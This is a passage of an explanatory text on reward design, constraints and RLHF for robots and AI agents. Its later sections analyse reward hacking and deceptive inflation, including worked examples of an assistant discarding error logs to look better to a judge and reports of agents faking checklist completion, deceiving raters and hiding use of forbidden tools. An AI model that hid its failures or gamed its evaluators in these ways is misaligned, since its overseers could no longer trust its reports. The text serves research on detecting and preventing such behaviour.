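The fixed penalty was too weak in the first task, where the agent kept harming bystanders, and too strong in the second, where it collected almost nothing. A designer could have tuned the penalty for each task, but would have had to retune it whenever the task changed. The steadier multiplier kept costs near 5 in both tasks. It responds to the current violation's size and rate of change as well as to the violations accumulated so far, which reduces the swings that a plain multiplier produces.

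Limits are harder to enforce in other tests. Liu and colleagues compared eleven methods on a simulated robot that has to reach targets while avoiding hazards, with an implied cost limit of 25. An agent that ignored costs earned a reward of 11.4 at a cost of 110. Adding a multiplier reduced the cost only to 90. Only one method stayed below 25, and its reward was negative. Their own method had the best ratio of reward to cost, earning 5.4 at a cost of 37, but it still exceeded the limit. They ran the tests on a laptop, so limited training may explain some of the failures.

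Poor learning may also explain some of the reward that agents appear to give up for safety. Tomilin and colleagues trained one agent only on the hardest health-item level and another on all three levels from easiest to hardest, with the same total amount of training. The first earned a reward of 6.7 at a cost of 3.9, and the second earned 18.8 at a cost of 4.9. A designer who saw only the first result might have loosened the cost limit to get more reward, when training on the levels in order would have nearly tripled the reward and kept the cost below 5.

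## Training a robot in simulation with a reward it could not compute itself

A limit on collisions works only if something detects them, and the cart's bumper may miss half. A simulator can detect them all, because it computes every position, speed and contact force. Designers of walking robots therefore train in simulation with rewards that depend on quantities the finished robot cannot measure. If the designer combines the goals in a weighted sum, the robot needs no rewards after training, so it doesn't matter that it can't compute them. But the robot still has to act safely using its own sensors, and some methods of transferring the simulator's information to the robot lose the caution the reward was meant to teach.

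### One walking robot's reward

In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot and a two-legged one to reach a goal across rough ground. Both robots used the same reward, a weighted sum of 14 terms. The program multiplies each weight by the step length, 0.02 seconds, except the weight on the one-off penalty for ending a run early.

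| Term | Weight | Among the finished robot's inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Near the goal in the last 4 seconds | 100 | Distance up to 2 metres, but not the time left |
| Facing the right way in the last 2 seconds | 50 | Direction, but not the time left |
| Moving towards the goal, or near it | 5 | Not its speed |
| Standing still at the goal | 5 | Posture, but not foot contact |
| Run ended early (fall, blow to the body, hard landing, no progress) | −10, once | Tilt, but not forces |
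| Each undesired event (slipping, stumbling, hitting itself and others) | −1 | Mostly not |
| Rolling motion of the body | −0.1 | Yes |
| Joint speed, torque and acceleration | −0.001 | Speed only |
| Abrupt changes of command | −0.01 | Yes |
| Contact force above the robot's own weight, squared | −0.00001 | No |
| Acceleration of body parts | −0.001 | No |
| Joint angle near its limit | −1,000 | Yes |
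| Joint speed near its limit | −1 | Yes |
| Joint torque near its limit | −1 | No |

The penalties for early endings, undesired events, contact force and acceleration are the main safety terms, and they depend largely on quantities missing from the robot's inputs. No term concerns a person in the robot's path. The last three terms keep the joints out of ranges where the simulation becomes unrealistic.

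A robot can learn from a penalty it can't sense if it can predict the penalty well enough from its other readings. Zhang and colleagues ended a run whenever a thigh accelerated too sharply on landing. They took their thresholds from studies of dogs (60 m/s²) and people (100 m/s²). The four-legged robot learned to lower itself gently onto its knees, and the two-legged one learned to draw in its landing leg.

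The weights also determine how much risk of falling the robot will accept. Over a whole run, the robot can earn up to 100 points from the position term and 50 from the heading term. Suppose a gap separates it from a goal 4 metres away. Pacing on the near side earns 20 points, crossing earns up to 150, and falling loses 10 and forfeits the rest. If we ignore discounting and the smaller terms, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 19%. This threshold suits a simulator, where falls are harmless and the robot has to practise. An owner might want far better odds on a real ledge, but the trained policy reflects the penalty used in simulation. Zhang and colleagues chose powers of ten for the penalty weights and kept each penalty's contribution well below the task rewards, so that the robot would learn without much tuning. They did not derive the weights from the harm a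 fall would do.

A robot could estimate some of the missing inputs, but only badly. A one-centimetre error in position over one time step becomes a 0.5 m/s error in speed, so Zhang and colleagues removed speed from the finished robot's inputs. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) explains that during a fall, errors in the estimated motion build up quickly and the robot can't determine which of its contacts with the ground are reliable.

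### Randomising the simulator

A policy trained on one simulated floor may fail on a real floor with different friction. Designers therefore vary the simulator from run to run, a technique called domain randomisation. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) gave each simulated robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to its readings and pushed it every ten seconds. *Stay Seated* (2026), which trains a humanoid to move about on a wheeled chair, varies foot friction from 0.3 to 1.2 and also gives the joint sensors a small constant error.

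Each randomised quantity becomes another part of the state that the robot can't observe. The range it is drawn from also acts as an assumption about how often the robot will meet each condition. If slippery floors are rare in training, slipping contributes little to the average reward, and the robot may learn to walk too fast for ice even if the penalty for a fall is large. A designer can therefore make the robot more or less cautious by changing the range, without changing the reward.

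Zhang and colleagues also deleted and corrupted camera data in training, and gave the robot a map that marks how uncertain each height is. When more data was missing than in training, the robot succeeded as often as before, and sometimes slightly more often. They suggest that the extra uncertainty made it more careful. When they switched off its upper front camera, it struggled with high obstacles.

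### A critic that sees more than the actor

Many of these robots learn by a method that uses two neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the return that will follow. Only the actor goes onto the real robot, so the designer can let the critic read the simulator's hidden state. This is asymmetric actor-critic training, and each round has five steps:

1. Thousands of simulated robots act, using only the readings that the real robot will have.
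2. The simulator computes the rewards from the full state.
3. The critic predicts the return from each moment, using the hidden state as well as the readings.
4. The program makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely, and the others less likely.
5. The program corrects the critic's predictions.

*PhoneBot* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small walking robot that is controlled by a smartphone and costs about $400 without the phone. Its actor receives 52 numbers from the phone's motion sensor, the joints and the user's command. Its critic receives 120, including the robot's true speed, the force in each motor and whether each foot is touching the ground. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the critic also receives the current reward and the random disturbances that the designers inject.

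The crossing example shows why it helps to give the critic information the cart lacks. Suppose C is 500 and an untrained cart with no sensor drives on or creeps with equal probability. A critic that can't see the person predicts a loss of 30 seconds every time. When the cart drives across an empty crossing, the result is 30 seconds better than predicted, so the program makes driving on more likely, although creeping is the better policy. A critic that sees the crossing is empty predicts a loss of only 5 seconds, so the same run increases the probability of driving on much less. The average update favours creeping by the same amount with either critic, but its variance is half as large with the critic that sees the person.

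The critic also needs to know what the actor has observed. Looking doesn't move the person, so a critic that sees only whether a person is there makes the same prediction before and after a look. A program that relies on those predictions would count the look as 2 seconds lost for no benefit, and the cart would learn not to look. Lambrechts and colleagues credit the solution to Baisero and Amato, who in 2022 gave the critic both the state and the actor's history. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the critic doesn't need the whole state, because any signal that depends on the state leaves the updates correct on average. In its experiments, critics given well-chosen signals did as well as or better than critics given the full state.

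Robot designers don't always meet the condition about history. In *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoids for forceful tasks, the actor receives its last five sets of readings, while the critic receives only the latest set, plus quantities hidden from the actor, such as the contact forces on the feet. The five sets span just 80 milliseconds, so the mismatch may do little harm there. It would matter more for a cart that had to remember what it saw earlier.

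### A teacher that sees more than the student

Unlike the critic, which never chooses actions, the teacher in teacher-student training is a policy that acts on the hidden state. The designer first trains the teacher by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's full state. A second network, the student, which is the only one that will run on the robot, then learns to predict the teacher's action from its own sensor readings while either the student or the teacher acts in the simulator.

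This is efficient because the teacher doesn't have to infer anything, and copying is easier than learning from rewards. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher in about 24 hours and a student in 8 on a single graphics card. Their student has a memory and learns to predict the teacher's summary of hidden quantities such as friction. A slippery floor affects the robot's joint readings, so the student can use recent readings to recover much of what the teacher knew.

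At the blind crossing, the student cannot detect a person unless it looks. The teacher sees the person directly, so it creeps when someone is there, drives on otherwise, and never takes the 2 seconds to look. If the student takes each action as often as the teacher did, it drives on 90% of the time, whether or not anyone is there.

| Policy | Expected seconds lost | Collisions | Expected total at C = 500 |
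|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with full sight | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Student copying the teacher's frequencies | 1 | 9% | 46 |
| Look, then creep only after an alarm | 3.35 | 1% | 8.35 |
| Creep | 10 | 0% | 10 |

A student that always took the teacher's most frequent action would do even worse, colliding on 10% of crossings. More demonstrations would not help, because none of them includes the action of looking. Raising the penalty C would not help either, because a teacher with full sight behaves the same way for any C above 10.

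Researchers call this shortfall the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes it as learning the teacher's policy with the privileged information averaged out. In its example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end or the other. The teacher walks straight to the goal. The student can see only a short way, so it copies "left" and "right" equally often and wanders until an end comes into view, although sticking to one direction would be faster. *RAIL* (2026) shows that the gap is avoided if the teacher's extra information makes no difference to its action once the student's observation is known. Where this condition fails, even small errors can carry the student into situations it doesn't know how to recover from.

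### Closing the gap

One remedy is to train a teacher that the student can copy. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward when the teacher's actions differ from the student's, and also trains the two networks to represent situations similarly. At the crossing, a heavy enough penalty would stop the teacher from using its view of the person. The teacher would then have to choose among policies the student can follow, such as looking first, and C would again affect the choice. But the designer also has to set the weight of the new penalty.

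Two later papers also align the teacher's internal representation with the student's. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) tests this on tasks similar to the crossing, in which the teacher never needs to turn but the student must keep turning to see where it is going. *RAIL* reports a small imitation gap in cases where earlier methods left a large one. Both papers use simulated tasks chosen to expose the problem, so they show that alignment can work but give less evidence of how often a real robot needs it.

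Another remedy is to let the student learn from rewards as well as from the teacher. On simulated terrain, Zhang and colleagues compared this with using either alone. A student that only copied the teacher did well on the kinds of terrain it had trained on but much worse on new ones. A student that learned only from rewards, with the same amount of training, struggled to discover how to move at all. The student that used both did best overall on new terrain. The researchers also withheld contact information from the teacher's actor, because the actor could learn without it and a wider gap between what the teacher and student observe can hurt the student.

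On real hardware, the four-legged robot crossed an unfamiliar obstacle course at up to 2 m/s, and the two-legged one kept its balance on a tilting cart. These results are strong evidence that the method teaches agility, but weaker evidence that it teaches looking before acting, because the robots' cameras run all the time and they give up nothing by looking.

Designers can also give the robot more of the information the teacher had. *TactileStep* (2026) adds pressure sensors to a humanoid's soles and converts the simulator's contact forces into the kind of signal those sensors produce. The robot can then sense how its feet meet the ground, while only the critics and the reward use the other hidden quantities.

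### Rewards satisfied in unintended ways

A reward can be based on the wrong measurement even when the simulator makes every measurement available. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, because it never built one by chance, so they added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for lifting it 3 centimetres off the table.

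In one early version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program measured the brick's height at the wrong point. Later accounts usually identify that point as the underside, which faces up when the brick is flipped. In another version, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because the reward for holding would stop before the reward for stacking began. In a third, it learned a grip that made stacking impossible. The simulator had the brick's exact position, but that did not prevent any of these failures.

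The final version succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also did without the extra rewards by starting each attempt partway through a successful run. The arm then learned only from the reward for the finished stack, so it had no intermediate reward to exploit. The researchers note that on a real arm, the more detailed rewards would need extra equipment to track the bricks.

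Walking robots also learn to exploit loopholes in their rewards. Before Rudin and colleagues tuned their nine reward weights, their robots often dragged a leg or carried their bodies oddly high or low. Hou and colleagues used 27 reward terms, and PhoneBot still sometimes learned to keep one foot in front and put most of its weight on the other, which strained that leg's motors. They removed this bias by training the actor on a left-right mirror image of every experience, without adding another reward term.

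### Limits in place of penalties

As the list of penalties grows, each new weight can upset the balance among those already set. Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned everything else into 11 limits, on things such as joint angles, body contact, foot slip and step timing. Their method adds the logarithm of the remaining margin under each limit to the score, instead of using a multiplier. The logarithm changes little while the margin is large but falls steeply as the policy nears the limit.

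They trained controllers for seven simulated robots weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms. Only one reward weight needed retuning, along with a few limits that depend on a robot's size or shape. Limits are easier to set than weights because they have physical units. In a worked example, an engineer who used only penalties needed nine rounds of adjustment to fix body contact, slipping and gait, while one who used limits needed three. Correcting the gait made the feet slip more in both cases. Slipping rose from 0.09 to 0.12 m/s with penalties and from 0.05 to 0.09 m/s with limits, still under the engineer's limit of 0.1 m/s. This is a single example devised by the method's inventors, and its engineer raised the penalties in large jumps.

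The limits are loose enough to allow body contact in up to 2.5% of steps, or 1.5 seconds per minute. The simulated robots stayed well below that, at 0.8% or less. Kim and colleagues also tested a real robot over about 25 minutes of outdoor walking. Its joint angles, speeds and torques were out of range at rates of 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2%, against limits of 2.5%. Its sensors could directly observe only these three of the 11 limited quantities, so the test did not cover body contact or slipping. The limits apply only while the teacher trains. The student copies the teacher, so an imitation gap could take it over a limit that the teacher stays within.

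Designers still use penalties. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) observes that learned walking controllers rarely account for constraints, and proposes a method with separate limits for training and for use on the real robot. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the penalty terms but adapts their weights. Zhang and colleagues (2026) and Hou and colleagues (2026) still use long weighted sums as rewards.

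### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the reward function. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), the model reads a description of the task and writes 16 candidate rewards in code. The system trains a policy with each one in simulation and reports how each reward term changed during training. The model then uses this report to write a better batch.

Good scores in simulation did not automatically carry over to hardware. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a four-legged robot trained with a reward that Eureka found without randomisation or any safety instruction had a forward speed of 0.0 m/s in reality. Its successor, DrEureka, prompted the model to write rewards with safety in mind and to choose the randomisation ranges. The safety instruction matters because a policy can raise its simulated score by overworking the motors. The failed robot lacked both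 the instruction and the randomisation, so its failure doesn't show how much either one contributes.

By October 2026, enough such systems existed to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, tested six of them under equal training budgets. The rewards varied widely in quality even within one batch. In one run, eight rewards for pressing a button led to success rates from 0% to 89%. Only four of the 30 design choices the researchers tried clearly helped.

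On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark reward was part of the cause, because hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot scored about as well.

In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's main reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The simulator computed that force exactly. A separate reward for the patient's preferences penalised the policy, but the search for a better reward did not use that separate reward. The researchers expect stronger language models to widen the difference between high scores and natural behaviour unless designers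 include naturalness in the objective or the feedback. Their study used only two raters, both of them authors, and no real robots.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tests generated rewards on real robot movements without risking an untried policy on a real machine. People steered a robot by remote control through successful and failed attempts at three tasks, including picking up a cube and lifting a pot. The generated rewards scored a successful attempt above a failed one in about 96.5% of comparisons. A reward that ignored how hard the robot squeezed would still pass this test as long as it scored the successful attempts higher.

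## Learning the reward from people who see only part of what happened

Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by showing people video clips of its attempts and asking which looked better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold something it wasn't touching. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

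The simulator had the exact positions of the hand and the object throughout. Only the people judging the clips lacked them, and the reward was learned from their answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) sets out the method behind this experiment, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The agent acts, and a program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who says which is better. A neural network called the reward model then looks for a reward that explains the answers. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards it predicts for clips A and B, it assumes that

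probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

If A leads by one point, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, 95%. The program adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the answers as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted rewards and produces new clips. The program also allows for a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

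The method suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. The paper gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. To write its reward by hand, a designer would have to define good scrambling as a function of sensor readings. OpenAI's researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. They also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward.

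Comparisons are even more appealing when there are several goals, because they seem to save the designer from choosing weights, but a supervisor can weigh only what they see or suspect. A supervisor who watches two trips by the delivery cart and picks the better one weighs delay against danger without naming a value of C. Training the reward model on many such choices gives an estimate of that value.

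The reward model can lack information too. In the 2017 robotics experiments, it scored each moment from the current observation and action alone. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that such a model, like a memoryless agent, can't distinguish histories that end in the same observation. The paper instead computes a belief along each recorded run and makes the reward depend on it. This gives the reward model more information, but it doesn't correct wrong answers from a judge who misread the run.

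### How good a run looks

In the model of Lang and colleagues, the judge's belief assigns a probability to every run that could have produced the judge's observations. A run's apparent return is then

apparent return = sum over possible runs of (judge's probability × true return)

The judge's preferences follow the same formula as before, applied to apparent returns. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as judgments of what really happened, so with unlimited comparisons it learns the apparent return. The best policy under the learned reward is then the one that looks best to the judge on average.

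A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew the agent's exact policy could work out that policy's expected return without any observations, so the apparent and true averages would agree. Real judges don't know the policy, which keeps changing during training.

Lang and colleagues measure two errors. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return falls short. They use these errors to define two failures, both relative to a policy that is truly best:

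- **Deceptive inflation** means that a policy has a higher average overestimation error and also a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification** means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return. The agent gives up real value to make a good impression.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next step. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

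Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that the state completely determines what the judge sees. Under that assumption, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

The theorem holds because, for any policy, the average apparent return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the policy that is truly best, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The theorem classifies the possible failures but does not measure the harm, which may be small.

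### The hidden error message

In the installation example, the software assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can now try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can log the outcome, or it can discard any error messages so that a failure leaves no trace. The judge would subtract a further r points for a hidden failure.

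Suppose the log mentions only the driver. The judge thinks there is a probability h that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it stopped after the driver. A failure in the log looks like 1 − 5 = −4 points. A hidden one looks like 1 − h(5 + r) points, so hiding looks better whenever

h < 5 ÷ (5 + r)

If r is 1, the judge has to be more than 83% sure of a cover-up before honesty looks better. If r is 20, that threshold falls to 20%. The table assumes that r is 1 and that the installation works half the time.

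| What the assistant does | True return | Apparent return, h = 50% | Apparent return, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs the outcome | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

At 50% suspicion, training selects the assistant that discards errors, which is deceptive inflation, but at 90% it selects the honest one. Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants with different values of h and r, and the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

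Suspicion can also do harm. If the installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the driver. But a judge with 90% suspicion thinks the resulting short log is probably a cover-up, even though the assistant hid nothing. The judge scores a fully logged attempt higher, at −2.5 points against −4.4, so training selects the attempt even though it will probably fail. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy.

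In another example, the assistant has installed Python and can add the NumPy package. By default, the installer reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no installation. The assistant can also ask for a long report, which the judge would rather not read. With even odds of success and a penalty of 1 for the long report, the quiet installation is truly best. Yet standard training never selects it, because a silent log looks equally good to the judge whether or not the assistant did the work, and doing the work risks a visible error. The trained assistant skips the installation if the judge gives more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, and asks for the long report if the judge gives less.

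### What the answers leave open

If the designer knew what the judge believed had happened, the program could look for a reward that explains the judge's answers given that belief. Lang and colleagues prove that even then, unlimited answers may not determine the reward. They define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the true return that would leave all the judge's answers the same.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have discarded errors. If the judge considers the two cases equally likely, the judge's answers show only that a success is worth 10 on average. A reward of 10 in both cases fits those answers, but a reward of 20 for success with errors discarded and 0 for success with normal logging fits them equally well. An assistant trained on the second reward would discard errors, even though the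 program had modelled the judge perfectly.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the judge's other answers determine the missing values. Lang and colleagues tested both examples in four settings where the standard method fails, using a simulated judge whose belief they knew exactly.

| Setting | Standard method | Judge's belief included |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Discards errors | Discards errors |
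| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Makes a logged attempt | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy, 90% trust in a silent log | Skips the installation | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 10% trust in a silent log | Writes the long report | Installs quietly (best) |

Including the belief gave the best policy in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the learned reward happened to be harmless. The theory explains only the other two successes, both in a world with a handful of states.

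When there is no ambiguity, a small error in what we assume people believe causes only a small error in the inferred return. But when ambiguity remains, some rewards that fit people's answers lead to worse behaviour than the standard method does. An agent could plan for the worst case among the rewards that fit, as inverse reward design does with written rewards. Lang and colleagues suggest such caution as future work.

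### Modelling what the judge notices

No one can write down a person's probabilities for every possible run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes the judge's belief as a short list of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or open to attack. The judge's score is a weighted sum of the features the judge believes are present. The program has to find the weights and then apply them to the features that are actually present.

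In one of their examples, a judge scores four pieces of code. One contains a security hole, but the judge misses it and sees no holes in the others. These scores can't determine the weight on security holes, so even a reward that favours holes fits them perfectly. The judge then scores a fifth piece and notices its security hole. If the judge gives valid code 4 points and otherwise identical code with the hole −6, the weight on security holes must be −10. The program can apply that weight to the piece with the missed hole, provided it has been told that the judge missed it.

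This requires much less than perfect sight. The judge may overlook a problem many times, as long as the examples are varied enough that the judge notices every kind of problem at least once. A supervisor who clearly saw a few of the cart's collisions could supply the penalty for all of them. The learned reward would still give no weight to a harm that never appears in any log.

Lang and Forré also prove that the program can use a larger set of features in place of the judge's own, if the judge's features and beliefs are weighted sums of the ones in that set and the scores leave no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal signals of a large AI model as this set. To imitate the judge's blind spots, the designer might show that model only what the judge saw, prompt it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it.

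Showing the model only what the judge saw is the easiest of these to try, and it reverses a common practice. Reward models are often trained on complete records, even though the judge who labelled them saw only part of each one. They therefore learn to give good scores to failures the judge couldn't see. A model trained only on the judge's view can't learn to do this. The hope is that it will then score complete records correctly when given them after training, but Lang and Forré report no experiments.

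### Agents whose raters see part of the work

The theory fits language-model agents well, because they may take hundreds of steps and people rarely read every step. Lang and Forré cite two experiments from 2024. In one, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge to make it look as if the model had completed a checklist. In the other, models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

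*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) tested agents on role-playing, online shopping and answering questions with a search tool. Some agents deceived their raters in the role-playing and shopping tasks before any further training. Reinforcement learning for task success then raised the rate of deception to nearly 100% on all three tasks. In the search task, agents also used forbidden tools without disclosing it.

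Those rates come from tasks in which actions invisible to the rater could substantially raise the agent's success, so they don't measure how often agents deceive people in ordinary use. But they show that training can make an occasional behaviour nearly universal when the reward favours it. The paper's method, e-PoG, brought deception close to 0% on all three tasks. Agents in these tests did not have to give up success to be honest, since e-PoG also produced an average of 15.3% more successes without forbidden tools than the strongest alternative in the search task and 39.8% more in the shopping task.

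### A weighting nobody chose

When there are several goals, a judge who sees only part of what happened distorts the trade-offs between them, because some goals are easier to see than others. Suppose the cart's supervisor believes a collision is as bad as 500 seconds of delay. The supervisor scores each trip in seconds from a log that records every delay but only one collision in 20, and assumes there was no collision when the log shows none.

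| Policy | True average loss | Average loss in the supervisor's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 50 | 2.5 |
| Look, then creep only after an alarm | 8.35 | 3.6 |
| Creep | 10 | 10 |

A cart trained on these scores drives on without looking. It behaves as though C were 25, a twentieth of 500, which is below the 37 at which looking becomes worthwhile. The supervisor never chose 25 and would reject it if asked. The trade-off changed because the log covers the two goals unevenly. If it had also missed 19 out of 20 seconds of delay, the weights of both goals would have shrunk by the same factor and the cart would have looked first.

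Distrusting every clean log equally barely helps. If the supervisor assumed a 5% chance of an unrecorded collision on every trip with a clean log, this would add 25 seconds to nearly every score, whatever the cart had done. The supervisor has to base the suspicion on something in the log. A trip with no delay means that the cart didn't look, and a supervisor who knows how busy the crossing is could add to its score the 50 seconds that such trips lose on average. That takes a correct model of the crossing and the cart, which is much of what the designer hoped to avoid by asking for a person's opinion.

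### Paying for a full view

The simplest remedy is to let the judge see more, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Full views are often hard to get, so Lang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining a few of them with many partial views that are easier to get.

At the crossing, suppose the supervisor watches complete video of one trip in ten, chosen at random, and scores the rest from the log. If the program averages all the scores, a collision loses 500 points when the log or the video shows it and nothing otherwise. The supervisor learns of 14.5% of collisions, so the effective penalty rises from 25 to about 72, which is enough to make the cart look first. The program would do better to learn the penalty from the video scores alone, which would give the full 500.

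This is slow when harms are rare. A cart that looks first hits someone in 1% of crossings, so videos of 100 out of 1,000 trips would show about one collision. The choice of trips also has to be unpredictable, because a cart that could tell which trips were on video could learn to be careful only on those.

### Asking the agent

An agent that sees everything could tell the judge what happened. Lang and colleagues propose letting judges question it about whatever matters to the reward. They connect this to the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has internally worked out. But the judge sees the agent's answers too, so if the reward depends on how good the run looks, training can favour reassuring answers just as it favours clean logs.

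*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the person's goals instead of seeking approval. In its model, the person knows the true reward, the assistant has to learn it, and both receive it. In one example, an assistant can install CUDA with logging switched on or off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the user's best choice is not to run it, for 0 points. With a log, the user runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5 points. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

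Even this assistant may sometimes have reason to hide information. Suppose a user sees a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can tell which ones are compatible with the user's other software. If it cannot message the user, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that an unlimited communication channel to the user removes the need for this, but note that real messages take time to read and may be misunderstood.

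An assistant might also hide information to learn what the user wants. In another of the paper's examples, it disguises one of two similar computers as a different type, because the user's choice will then reveal a preference that matters for later jobs. Or it might hide information to make a decision easier. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings, one worthless and the other worth either 1 or 7 points. A full manual shows the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. The user in this model is more likely to err when the options look close. With the paper's figures, the user averages 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

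A designer who responded to the CUDA example by penalising every omission would also penalise useful summaries. Omissions do less damage if the person knows the assistant's policy. For example, someone who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one.

### Separate models for separate goals

The designer can ask which run is better on each goal, rather than overall, and train a separate model on each set of answers. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, did this for small language models, using another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to compare pairs of responses on about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). Williams then combined the models' scores into one reward with a scalarisation function.

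The combined models predicted people's preferences better than a single model did. A small model with separate scores for each principle was slightly more accurate than a single-score model about 20 times its size. In conversations, people also preferred the larger chatbot trained with separate scores to one trained with a single score, by a wide margin. Changing the scalarisation made no measurable difference, even from a weighted sum to the worst-goal rule. This may reassure chatbot designers, but the two rules can still lead to very different policies for the cart.

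Separate scores can also reveal a weighting that nobody chose. When Williams fitted the weights to a set of human preferences, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, which means people tended to prefer the more sycophantic response. A single reward model would have learned that preference without revealing it. With separate models, a designer can set the weight to zero or reverse it without collecting new answers. Doing so slightly lowered agreement with the human data, which is expected when the data contain a preference the designer doesn't want to teach.

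The designer can also require one of the learned scores to stay below a limit. Safe RLHF, published by Josef Dai and colleagues in 2023, trains a reward model on judgements of how helpful a response is and a cost model on judgements of how harmful it is. A multiplier then sets the penalty for harm.

The limit still applies only to the harm the judges notice. If the log records only one collision in 20, the cart could keep driving when it can't see and meet the 0.5% limit. But separate models let different people supply the answers. Customers can judge whether parcels arrive on time, and an investigator with the street's camera footage can judge whether anyone was hurt.

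## Testing the reward before and after training

The designer can test a reward function before any agent trains on it, whether a person wrote the function or a program learned it from comparisons. The easiest test is to take two runs that everyone would rank the same way and calculate by hand whether the better one gets more reward.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, asking the authors for details the papers left out. For nine of the ten, they could compare the scores of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crashing car higher.

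One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This reward adds 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 0.00002 points if a collision wrecks the car completely. That penalty equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. Another of the seven penalises any difference from a target speed, so a car that stays parked until time runs out scores −3,711, while the car that crashes scores 175.

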